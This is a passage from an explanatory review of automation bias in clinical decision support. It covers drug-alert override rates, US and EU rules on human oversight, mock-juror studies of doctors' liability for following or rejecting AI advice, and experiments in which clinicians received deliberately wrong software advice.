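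Even if the system's probabilities are exactly right, 24 of every 100 such patients have something else. To override usefully, the doctor would have to work out what the treatment would do to those patients, then find out whether this patient is one of them. She has little time to do so. Holm and colleagues suggest that overruling the system may also feel like overruling a senior colleague on the phone.

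EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they significantly affect a person, and official guidance requires human involvement to be meaningful. Holm and colleagues quote the guidance as requiring someone with the "authority and competence to change the decision", who should also consider all the relevant data. A junior doctor who needs a consultant's permission to depart from the software's advice would arguably not meet this requirement.

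A clinician who overrides a recommendation also needs an alternative. A nurse who distrusts an insulin dose at two in the morning can refuse to give it, but the patient still needs insulin, so somebody has to calculate another dose. If nobody on the ward can, the nurse will probably give the recommended one. A doctor who rejects valsartan for the 70-year-old needs another way to control the patient's blood pressure, such as a lower dose of amlodipine with a second drug.

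### Override rates for drug alerts

Most of the evidence on overrides comes from drug alerts. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed 17 papers for *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

More recent rates are mostly near the top of that range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts for inpatients, and cites other recent studies with rates of 91%, 94% and 96%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts of many kinds, and gave no reason for 37.7%.

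These rates don't show whether the clinicians were right, so some researchers have asked reviewers to judge individual overrides. Nanji, Slight and colleagues did this in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014). Clinicians had overridden 52.6% of 157,483 alerts, and the reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. The figure was 92% for allergy alerts but 12% for alerts that recommended a change because of poor kidney function.

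*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts over three years. The researchers reviewed eight random overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. Among the 158 inappropriate overrides, 45 put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, 34 at risk of serotonin syndrome (a dangerous excess of serotonin) and 26 at risk of heart damage.

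If the same share applied to all roughly 14,900 overrides in those practices, about 4,700 would have been inappropriate. But the sample came only from the heaviest overriders. They may have been less careful than their colleagues or seen more alerts that deserved to be overridden, so the true number could be higher or lower.

Override figures from one hospital also don't reliably apply to another. Allergy overrides were the most defensible kind in the study by Nanji and colleagues, but at the Saudi hospitals the reviewers most often found drug-allergy overrides inappropriate. One possible reason is that allergy lists differ in quality. If a list includes every drug that once upset a patient's stomach, doctors will be right to override most of the alerts it triggers.

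Whether an override was "appropriate" is also a reviewer's opinion. Reviewers have more time than the prescriber had, but they work from the record and may not know what the patient told the prescriber. Whether the patient was later harmed is also an unreliable guide to whether the override was sensible.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians stop paying attention to alerts because they have seen too many that didn't matter. At the Saudi hospitals, the software generated 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, compared with 38 for outpatients. A doctor who orders ten drugs for a new inpatient would see about 32 alerts, and reading each for ten seconds would take more than five minutes. If only one or two of them mattered, the doctor would soon learn to close them all without reading them, including the important ones.

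The obvious remedy is to show fewer alerts. The practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had screened their interaction alerts to minimize unimportant ones, and clinicians there accepted 40%, compared with 8% of interaction alerts in the hospital study. The comparison is weak because primary care and hospital wards differ in many ways, but screening plausibly helped. Screening will also occasionally remove a warning that mattered, and a doctor who has come to expect warnings may then miss the problem.

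High override rates alone don't prove that clinicians are fatigued. A cardiologist may read every alert about two heart drugs and override them all because the patient has taken the combination safely for years. The log would look much the same if the cardiologist had dismissed the alerts without reading them.

### Why the override rate doesn't measure safety

In this invented example, doctors at two hospitals behave the same way. They correctly override every alert that doesn't matter and wrongly override 20% of those that do. The hospitals differ only in how many of their alerts matter.

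| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alerts that matter | 50 | 500 |
| Alerts overridden | 960 (96%) | 600 (60%) |
| Overrides that were appropriate | 950 of 960 (99%) | 500 of 600 (83%) |
| Important alerts overridden | 10 | 100 |

Hospital A has the higher override rate, but its doctors miss a tenth as many important alerts as hospital B's. The override rate mainly reflects how many of the alerts were irrelevant. The share of appropriate overrides is also misleading, because it makes hospital B's doctors look worse although they are just as careful.

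A low override rate can be just as misleading. In Ying and colleagues' insulin trial, doctors overrode only about 1% of the recommended doses. Without the patients' glucose readings, that rate could have come from doctors who approved almost every dose without reading it. Software can also lower the rate by making overrides tedious, for example by requiring a typed explanation for each override but not for an acceptance.

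The share of wrong advice that clinicians catch and the share of right advice they reject matter more than the overall override rate. A hospital can estimate these shares only by reviewing accepted recommendations as well as overridden ones, and few alert studies review both. Experiments that deliberately include wrong advice can directly measure how much of it clinicians catch.

### How clinicians handle treatment advice

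Most drug alerts require a yes or no, but a treatment recommendation can have several parts, and clinicians often accept only some of them. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues studied this in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023). They built an interface that recommends sepsis treatment and explains its recommendations, then asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while using it to make decisions.

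Some clinicians ignored the advice and some trusted it. Clinicians also often followed some parts of a recommendation and rejected or delayed others, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation. For example, a doctor might agree to start a vasopressor but give less fluid than the software proposed because the patient has a weak heart. A log with only "accept" and "override" as options could not record that decision accurately.

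Clinicians have room to negotiate with an AI's recommendations for sepsis because doctors disagree about how to treat it, and patients can die even after good decisions. For the same reasons, it is hard to tell whether negotiating improves care, and a study of 24 clinicians thinking aloud is not enough to find out. The explanations generally increased clinicians' confidence in the AI, which helps patients only when the advice is good.

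In the 2024 preprint *Intricacies of Human-AI Interaction in Dynamic Decision-Making for Precision Oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues measured how much AI advice changes clinicians' decisions. They gave 13 radiation oncology physicians and residents the cases of past patients midway through treatment, when a doctor can raise the radiation dose to control the tumor better or lower it to spare healthy tissue. Each clinician first chose a dose unaided, then chose again after seeing the software's recommended dose, its predicted trade-off between tumor control and side effects, and its uncertainty.

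Four clinicians assessed both lung and liver cancers, so there were 17 sets of evaluations, with 144 decisions in all. After seeing the advice, the clinicians changed 41 of 72 lung decisions (57%) and 34 of 72 liver decisions (47%). They made most of the lung changes to improve tumor control and most of the liver changes to reduce damage to healthy tissue. They also agreed with one another more after seeing the advice.

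Individual doctors varied widely around these averages. Among those assessing lung cancer, two changed none of their decisions, while at least one changed every decision. The software's effect therefore depended heavily on which doctor used it, which makes its effect in a new hospital hard to predict.

Niraula and colleagues conclude that clinicians moved toward the software's advice. The size of each change correlated with how far the clinician's first dose had been from the recommended one (0.53 for lung and 0.60 for liver, where 1 is a perfect correlation). But both quantities are differences from the same first dose. If a clinician happened to choose an unusually high first dose, the second dose and the software's dose would both tend to be lower than that, so some of the correlation could appear even if nobody used the advice. A comparison group that made the decision twice without the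 software would have shown how much.

The study also can't show whether the changed doses were better, because the patients had already received their treatment and nobody knows how they would have fared on another dose. Clinicians were generally more confident when their doses were closer to standard practice. Some may therefore have resisted good advice because it was unusual, though the same caution would protect patients from bad advice.

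### What the law requires

In the United States, software that advises clinicians is exempt from device regulation only if it meets four criteria, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis of the advice. The FDA explained how it applies this criterion in its January 2026 guidance.

*AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece by an emergency physician who has joined an AI company, says the new guidance allows AI tools to operate with less oversight when they assist doctors, and that the exemption applies only when a doctor is involved.

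A program could meet the condition by displaying its sources, its logic and the patient data it used, even if doctors have no time to read them. The condition is also hard for learned models to meet. Holm and colleagues note that anyone can in principle trace the calculations inside a neural network, but that the features it relies on may have no meaning in clinical language. A doctor who can see that a hundred variables contributed to a valsartan recommendation may still not know why the software made it.

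The EU's AI Act treats human oversight as an additional safeguard. Under Article 14, makers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, particularly when a system gives recommendations for people to act on.

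Article 26 also requires hospitals and other users of these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This covers most of what a clinician needs to use an override. The article doesn't mention time, though a regulator could read "support" to include it. Being aware of automation bias is a modest requirement, since a doctor can know about the bias and still accept a wrong dose at the end of a long shift.

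In the United States, the maker of a blood-pressure recommender can sell it without FDA review if doctors can review its advice and it meets the other criteria. In the EU, if the same recommender is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, the maker must provide for human oversight and also meet the AI Act's requirements on data, accuracy and risk management. The US system therefore relies more on doctors to catch errors, and the risk is greater there if they don't.

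An amending law postponed the Act's high-risk duties. Those for AI in medical devices and other regulated products now apply from August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

### Liability for following or rejecting advice

A doctor can harm a patient and face a lawsuit by following wrong AI advice or by overriding correct advice. Some experiments suggest that jurors judge a doctor who wrongly overrides the AI more harshly than one who makes the same error without AI.

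Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the best-known experiment, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in NEJM AI in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. In the chest case, the patient died after a delay in treatment. The researchers randomly varied whether the case involved AI, whether the AI had detected the abnormality and whether jurors learned the AI's error rates.

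| Brain-bleed case | Jurors siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | About 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI detected the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in all four versions, but the share of jurors who sided with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher when AI had detected the bleed than when no AI was used. In the chest case, where the radiologist missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had detected it. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that this share was also higher than when the AI agreed with the radiologist.

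People blamed the radiologist less when they were told the AI's error rates, including when the AI and the radiologist had disagreed. Many AI warnings are false alarms, so a radiologist who dismisses one has not necessarily been careless. Bernstein suggests that people often assume AI gets everything right and become more sympathetic to the doctor once they learn that it doesn't. A hospital that wants doctors to override freely should therefore keep reliable figures on how often the software is wrong.

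These cases concern diagnosis, so they apply only loosely to treatment advice. The radiologist either saw the bleed or didn't, and everyone later knew it was there. If a patient on amlodipine has a stroke after the doctor rejected a switch to valsartan, nobody can know whether the switch would have prevented it. A jury might also accept both drugs as reasonable. The penalty for disagreeing with AI could well be smaller in such a case.

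The scenarios also include only overrides that turned out badly. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm is unlikely to face a lawsuit over it, so juries rarely see the benefits of overriding. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, which could strengthen or weaken their first impressions.

How the radiologist used the AI also mattered in a 2026 study by the same team in Nature Health. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors faulted a radiologist who read the scan once, while 53% faulted one who read it twice. Jurors seem to give credit for visible effort, but a busy radiologist may not have time for a second reading.

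Doctors can also protect themselves by ordering more tests. Suppose a recommender warns that the 70-year-old may have heart failure, but the doctor is fairly sure that amlodipine caused the swelling. A heart scan would protect the doctor if the warning proved right, and it might also help the patient. But if doctors order a scan after every such warning, many patients will have unnecessary tests. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that these tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort and raise healthcare costs for everyone.

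Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier experiment in which legal scholars at Georgetown University and ETH Zurich asked a representative sample of 2,000 US adults to judge a physician who had used AI to make a treatment decision. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Each participant judged one of the four combinations.

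Physicians faced less risk of blame if they accepted the AI's recommendation of standard care than if they rejected it. They gained no similar protection from rejecting a nonstandard recommendation and giving standard care instead. This is surprising because doctors have traditionally defended themselves by showing that they did what most colleagues would have done. A doctor might therefore have a legal reason to accept standard advice but no clear legal reason to reject nonstandard advice, even though nonstandard advice probably deserves more scrutiny.

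The two experiments suggest that fear of being sued could push doctors toward accepting AI advice, which is the tendency Article 14 is meant to counter. The strength of this effect is unclear because both experiments measured the views of members of the public rather than doctors' behavior. Bettelheim also notes that courts have set few precedents on AI and malpractice.

On November 9, 2026, the American Medical Association's House of Delegates adopted a policy of seeking legal protection for physicians who don't use an AI tool or who reject its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The association also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective AI product harms a patient. Bettelheim adds that it wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance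 data.

Legally protecting doctors who reject AI advice would make overrides easier, and disclosing performance data would help doctors decide when to override. But broad protection could cover careless overrides. If a doctor dismisses a correct allergy warning without reading it and the patient has a severe reaction, the patient should still have a claim even though the warning came from AI. A narrower law could protect only doctors who record a reasonable ground for rejecting the advice.

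The association had already published guidance that supports sharing responsibility. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* summarizes its October 2026 framework for AI that performs clinical functions. The framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A physician with the final say over a prescription has considerable authority, so they would keep some of the responsibility. A hospital that gives the physician two minutes to decide would have some too, as would a maker that knew about a fault and didn't disclose it.

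Contracts can undermine this division. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the association's separate liability framework targets vendor indemnification clauses, which can require the buyer to cover the vendor's legal costs. A hospital could therefore end up paying for a fault in software it could not inspect. Separately, Johns Hopkins researchers cited by Bettelheim found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, apparently because physicians seem to be in control.

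Holm and colleagues suggest no-fault compensation, which would avoid much of the argument over blame by paying patients for unexpected harm without requiring proof of negligence. New Zealand has had such a scheme since 1974, though between 1992 and 2005 patients had to show a medical error. Under no-fault compensation, the junior doctor's patient could be paid without a court having to decide whether the doctor, the hospital or the software's maker was at fault. Doctors would also have one less reason to accept advice they doubt. The drawbacks are the cost of paying more patients and a weaker deterrent against careless treatment.

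Liability rules can also influence how makers design their software. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) analyzes how developers can design both the recommendations and the record on which later liability depends. For example, a maker that is liable for omitting warnings but not for giving unnecessary ones has a reason to warn about every possible interaction. If a patient is then harmed, the log will probably show that the doctor overrode a warning, even if it was one of 32 on the screen that morning.

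## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias covers only the errors that come from relying on the software, so researchers have to separate them from the errors doctors make by themselves. When a doctor orders a wrong dose that the software recommended, the recommendation may have misled her, or she might have ordered it anyway. The methods for separating the two kinds of error come from aviation.

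### From the cockpit to the clinic

Airlines automated tasks such as navigation and fault detection partly to reduce human error. In the 1990s, psychologists began testing whether the automation introduced new errors. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published experiments in 1993 on automation-induced complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it usually works. In 1996, Mosier and Skitka defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The heuristic, or mental shortcut, is to assume that the computer has already checked.

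*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates used a flight simulator. They tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed the correct response. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told participants that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

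Participants with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided group also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. The aid still helped on balance, as the aided group responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events and the unaided group to 84. Aided participants didn't think it was infallible, estimating on average that it caught 81% of events when it actually caught 94%.

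*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review focused on healthcare, uses a looser definition, the tendency to over-rely on automation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy brief, uses nearly the same one. The 1996 definition describes something a person stops doing, which researchers can observe. To measure over-reliance, they must first decide how much reliance is too much, which is hard when the software is often better than the doctor.

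Researchers now apply the term to language models too. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that fluent, confident text makes the bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

### A prescribing case of each error

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, gives an example of a commission error in treating a patient who has both HIV and a cryptococcal infection, a fungal disease that can attack the lining of the brain. A doctor makes the error by following a model's advice to start HIV drugs at once, without looking up the recommended delay. If treatment starts too early, the recovering immune system can cause dangerous inflammation around the infection.

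For an omission error, suppose the 70-year-old with swollen ankles also takes spironolactone, prescribed by another clinic, and the doctor switches the amlodipine to valsartan. Spironolactone and valsartan both raise potassium. The software normally warns about the combination, but spironolactone isn't on its list of the patient's medications, so no warning appears and the doctor signs the order. Asking the patient about other tablets would have revealed the problem.

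Omission errors are harder for a hospital to find afterwards because the log shows an ordinary prescription with no alert and no override, whereas a commission error leaves a record of the wrong advice. Clinicians may also be more prone to omission errors, since Challen and colleagues report that automation bias seems to be strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

### Effects that look similar

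Several other effects can lead a doctor to the same wrong prescription, or to a different one for the opposite reason.

| Effect | What happens | What distinguishes it from automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | The doctor watches the software less closely because it is usually right | It can last for months without causing an error, until the software fails |
| Anchoring | The doctor's final dose stays close to the first number she saw | A colleague's suggestion would have had the same effect |
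| Loss of skill | The doctor can no longer work out the dose herself | The errors continue when the software is off |
| Justified reliance | The doctor follows good software after making every check worth making | More checking would have cost more than it gained |
| Rejecting good advice | The doctor overrides a correct recommendation | Following the software would have prevented the error |

Researchers disagree about the boundary between complacency and automation bias. Skitka counts both omission and commission errors as automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice, so the spironolactone case would be complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats the two as overlapping results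 of how people direct their attention. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* defines complacency more broadly, to include weakened skill.

The last of these usages is the least helpful, because loss of skill needs a different remedy. A doctor who has only stopped checking potassium can start again, but one who has forgotten why it matters needs training. The term "complacency" is most useful when it means the reduced monitoring that makes errors likely. According to Challen and colleagues, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift.

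People also reject good advice, sometimes a lot of it. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants judged which of two kinds of signal they were seeing, with help from an accurate aid that also displayed how certain it was. The aid would be right about 93% of the time if both signals were equally common and it favored neither. Participants used its advice so inefficiently that their performance was close to that of the worst model in the comparison, and they combined information less well than pairs of people do. A hospital that warned its doctors only about automation bias could lead them to reject more good advice.

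### Biased or unlucky?

Justified reliance is the hardest of these effects to separate from automation bias. Suppose a doctor has to choose between two doses. By herself she is right for 80% of patients, while the software is right for 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. For 100 patients, the possibilities are:

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72 | 8 |
| Doctor wrong | 18 | 2 |

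The doctor and the software disagree about 26 patients, and the software is right about 18 of them. If the doctor has nothing else to go on, she should follow the software every time, which halves her errors from 20 to 10. She will be unlucky with the other eight patients, because she will replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

But doctors usually have information besides the software's advice. Suppose the patient's potassium result was one click away and would have exposed the mistake, and the doctor would have opened it if she had been working without the software. She then used the advice in place of a check, so she was biased under the 1996 definition, even though the software is usually better than she is. She was equally biased if she skipped the same check for the previous patient and the advice was right.

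The doctor doesn't have time to check every recommendation. If each check takes a minute and 100 checks catch five of the software's ten errors, she prevents one error for every 20 minutes of checking. That is clearly worthwhile for a blood thinner but perhaps not for a mild antacid. Whether she was biased therefore depends on what a careful doctor would have checked, given the stakes and the time available, and reasonable people can disagree about that. Skitka's experiment avoided this problem because participants knew the gauges were always right, but doctors rarely have a source that reliable.

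A doctor can also be too skeptical of the software in general and still skip a check that mattered. If she followed the software in a random half of their disagreements, she would be right for 85 patients, more than if she worked alone but fewer than if she always followed it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* describes this pattern in people with highly reliable aids. It also describes people who keep relying on aids that are less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore them, which is over-reliance on any definition.

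### Two ways to measure it

One way to measure automation bias is to compare how often clinicians make errors when software gives them wrong advice with how often they make errors on the same cases without the software. The control is needed because clinicians also make errors on their own. If doctors miss 60% of dangerous prescriptions when the software fails to warn them and 50% when they have no software, the software accounts for only 10 percentage points of the misses. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

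Commission errors are harder to compare between groups with and without an aid, because the group without it receives no advice to follow. Skitka therefore reported them only for the group with the aid. An experimenter can still make the comparison by counting how often people without the aid make the same wrong choice.

A control group shows how many extra errors the software causes, but not how. Participants may have skipped a check, or they may have made the check and believed the software anyway. Those without software may also be unusually careful because they know nothing will warn them. The comparison also detects bias only when the advice is wrong, so it misses checks that participants skipped when the advice was right.

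In the other method, clinicians answer a case, see the advice and then answer again. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) describes such an experiment by Goddard and colleagues, in which clinicians prescribed for 20 hypothetical patients and could change each prescription after seeing advice that was sometimes wrong. Unlike a difference between averages, a switch from a right answer to a wrong one is evidence that the advice changed a particular clinician's mind about a particular patient.

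This method probably understates the bias in practice, because clinicians think the case through before they see the advice, whereas a real recommender often shows its proposal first. It also misses cases where wrong advice confirms a wrong first answer and the clinician stops looking. But the method can also overstate the bias, because some people change their answers on second thoughts. Without a comparison group that answers twice with no advice, those changes are counted as effects of the software.

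Counting only harmful switches also makes sensible behavior look like bias. The doctor who always follows the software that is 90% accurate switches from right to wrong for eight patients in 100, but from wrong to right for 18. A study therefore needs to report both numbers.

### Nine prescriptions with one dangerous drug each

The clearest measurement of automation bias in prescribing comes from *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), which used a no-advice control. The study recruited 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees. Each student used a simulated system to prescribe for nine patients. Every scenario gave a brief history and a list of three or eight medicines to prescribe, exactly one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three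 as significant.

Each student worked through three scenarios without alerts, three with correct support and three with incorrect support. The researchers randomly assigned scenarios to these conditions. Correct support flagged only the dangerous medicine. Incorrect support gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and showed a false alert for a safe one.

The students could open a standard drug reference at any time, and the researchers told them to trust it over the alerts if the two conflicted. The researchers also said that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, so the students should always double-check.

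An omission error meant failing to detect the dangerous medicine, while a commission error meant leaving out the safe medicine flagged by the false alert. Lyell and colleagues also counted how often students left out a comparable safe medicine in scenarios without a false alert.

| | No support | Correct support | Incorrect support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios analyzed | 324 | 338 | 356 |
| Omission errors | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
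| Commission errors | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Working alone, the students missed about half of the dangerous medicines. Correct alerts eliminated most of these errors. When the software gave no alert about the danger, students missed 77.8%, most of which they would have missed without the software. The measured automation bias for omissions is the increase over working alone, which was 28.7 percentage points. For commission errors, the increase was 56.9 points, and almost all of it came from the false alert.

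The reported 86.6% rise in total prescribing errors with incorrect support is somewhat misleading because it compares raw counts from different numbers of scenarios. The rise per scenario was about 70%. The totals also include slips unrelated to the alerts, such as transcription mistakes.

Students also made the opposite mistake of overriding correct alerts, which accounted for the 8.3% of omission errors with correct support. They often did this because the medicine treated the patient's condition or the patient was already taking it.

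Lyell and colleagues expected more automation bias in complex scenarios and when a dose calculation interrupted the student, but they found no effect of either. The complex scenarios may not have been much harder, since students working alone missed 48.3% of the dangerous medicines in them and 45.8% in the simple ones. The interruption appeared only when a student opened the drug information, so the analysis excludes 62 scenarios in which the student never opened it. The exclusion matters little, because the three omission rates would be 47.1%, 8.3% and 77.1% if all the interrupted scenarios were left out.

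Automation bias seems to arise partly because people check less when they have software. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, found that fewer participants opened the relevant references when the software gave incorrect support than when they had no support, and that those who spent less of their time on references made more errors of both kinds. But the 2017 paper cites experiments in which people viewed all the information they needed to recognize that the automation was wrong and followed it anyway.

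The participants were students with little prescribing experience, and no real patients were at risk. Experienced doctors would probably miss fewer of the dangerous medicines without alerts, but that doesn't show how much they would rely on the alerts when they had them. The study is good evidence that automation bias exists in prescribing, but its percentages aren't reliable estimates of the rates in hospitals.

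### How often the software has to be right

The same figures show how accurate the support would have to be to do more good than harm. Let *p* be the share of scenarios in which it is right. The support breaks even on omission errors when the students miss as many dangerous medicines with it as without it:

8.3*p* + 77.8(1 − *p*) = 49.1

*p* = (77.8 − 49.1) / (77.8 − 8.3) ≈ 41%

Support that is right more than 41% of the time therefore reduces omission errors. The threshold is this low because the students missed so many dangerous medicines without support.

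When commission errors are included, the support must be correct more often to reduce the total number of errors. If omission and commission errors count equally, the students made 56.5 errors per 100 scenarios without support (49.1 + 7.4), 13.6 with correct support and 142.1 with incorrect support. The last figure can exceed 100 because a student could make both errors in one scenario.

*p* = (142.1 − 56.5) / (142.1 − 13.6) ≈ 67%

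In the experiment, the support was right in half of the scenarios that had it, which is between the two thresholds. Students therefore averaged fewer omission errors with support than without it (about 43 per 100 scenarios instead of 49), but more errors in total (about 78 instead of 57).

The two errors are rarely equally bad. Failing to catch a potentially lethal drug is much worse than leaving out a vitamin, but leaving out insulin because of a false alert could also be fatal. The break-even point depends heavily on how much weight each error is given.

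| How the errors count | Support must be right in more than |
|---|---|
| Only omission errors count | 41% of scenarios |
| An omission error is five times as bad | 49% |
| Both are equally bad | 67% |
| A commission error is five times as bad | 86% |
| Only commission errors count | 96% |

The final figure is so high because correct support had almost no commission errors to prevent. The students rarely left out a safe medicine unless they saw a false alert.

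These thresholds all assume that each list contains one dangerous medicine. Most real prescriptions contain none, so there are fewer errors for correct alerts to prevent but just as many chances for false alerts. If only one scenario in ten contained a dangerous medicine, and students responded to false alerts as they did in the experiment, the support would have to be right in about 91% of scenarios, with both errors counted equally.

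The threshold also rises with the user's skill. If a doctor misses only 20% of dangerous medicines when working alone, and her error rates with support match the students', the support would need to be right 83% of the time to reduce her omission errors. Her error rates with support would probably be lower than the students', which would lower the threshold.

Real software can also fail silently without raising a false alert, or the reverse. In this experiment, every silent failure came with a false alert for another medicine, and some students may have stopped looking because they thought the alert had found the problem. If so, the 77.8% figure overstates the effect of silent failure alone.

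The calculation also assumes that the error rates stay the same however accurate the software is. Lyell and colleagues warn that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so a better system could leave clinicians less able to catch its remaining mistakes. In the extreme case, if users missed every danger the software missed and obeyed every false alert, they would make 200 errors per 100 scenarios when the software was wrong, and the break-even point with equal weights would rise from 67% to 77%.

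Software well above that level would still be better than none, but an upgrade could increase errors. With the error rates from the experiment, support that is right 90% of the time leaves about 26 errors per 100 scenarios. If users stop checking altogether after an upgrade, errors fall to about 23 if the new version is right 95% of the time, but rise to about 29 if it is right only 92% of the time. In the second case, anyone who compared the two versions on accuracy alone would choose the worse one.

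## Experiments with wrong advice

The students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment had little experience. Practicing doctors have more, and they see how their patients do after treatment, which should help them notice when software is wrong. Researchers have tested whether clinicians notice by deliberately giving them wrong advice, mostly about invented patients.

### Learning from patients with the wrong label

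In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as low in sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and learned immediately whether the patient recovered. The labels were wrong because the drug had the same effect in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

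Vinas and colleagues ran this twice with different physicians, once with a drug that worked and once with a useless one.

| | Drug that works | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians analyzed | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
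| Effectiveness rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels when they chose whom to treat, and they still believed the labels after seeing 60 outcomes. They also rated the useless drug almost as highly as the one that worked.

Treating one group less often made the wrong label look right. In the first experiment, the share of patients who recovered in each group was roughly:

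"High sensitivity": (89.3% × 70%) + (10.7% × 20%) ≈ 65%

"Low sensitivity": (55.7% × 70%) + (44.3% × 20%) ≈ 48%

About five fewer of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients recovered, but only because fewer of them got the drug. A physician who remembered how many patients recovered in each group would have concluded that the AI was right. Only a comparison of the treated patients would have revealed the error, because 70% of them recovered in both groups.

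In the second experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered whatever the physicians did, so overall recovery can't explain the results. But the average physician saw about 16 "high sensitivity" patients take the useless drug and recover, compared with about 8 "low sensitivity" patients. When people often see a treatment followed by a recovery, they tend to assume the treatment caused it, which Vinas and colleagues call a causal illusion. The evidence against the drug came from untreated patients, including about 13 of the 19 in the "low sensitivity" group who recovered without it. Physicians still gave the drug an average rating of 47.2 for that group.

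The ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, the same as the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have reported how often treated patients recovered without subtracting how often untreated patients did. That mistake would inflate the ratings, but it wouldn't produce a gap between the two groups.

The physicians had some reason to defer to the AI, because they knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels might have been sensible under those conditions. This is a good defense of the first few decisions but a weaker one of the final ratings. The experiments had no group that saw labels from a human expert, so they don't show that an AI's label is more persuasive than a person's. The participants came from an online survey platform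 and reported their own profession.

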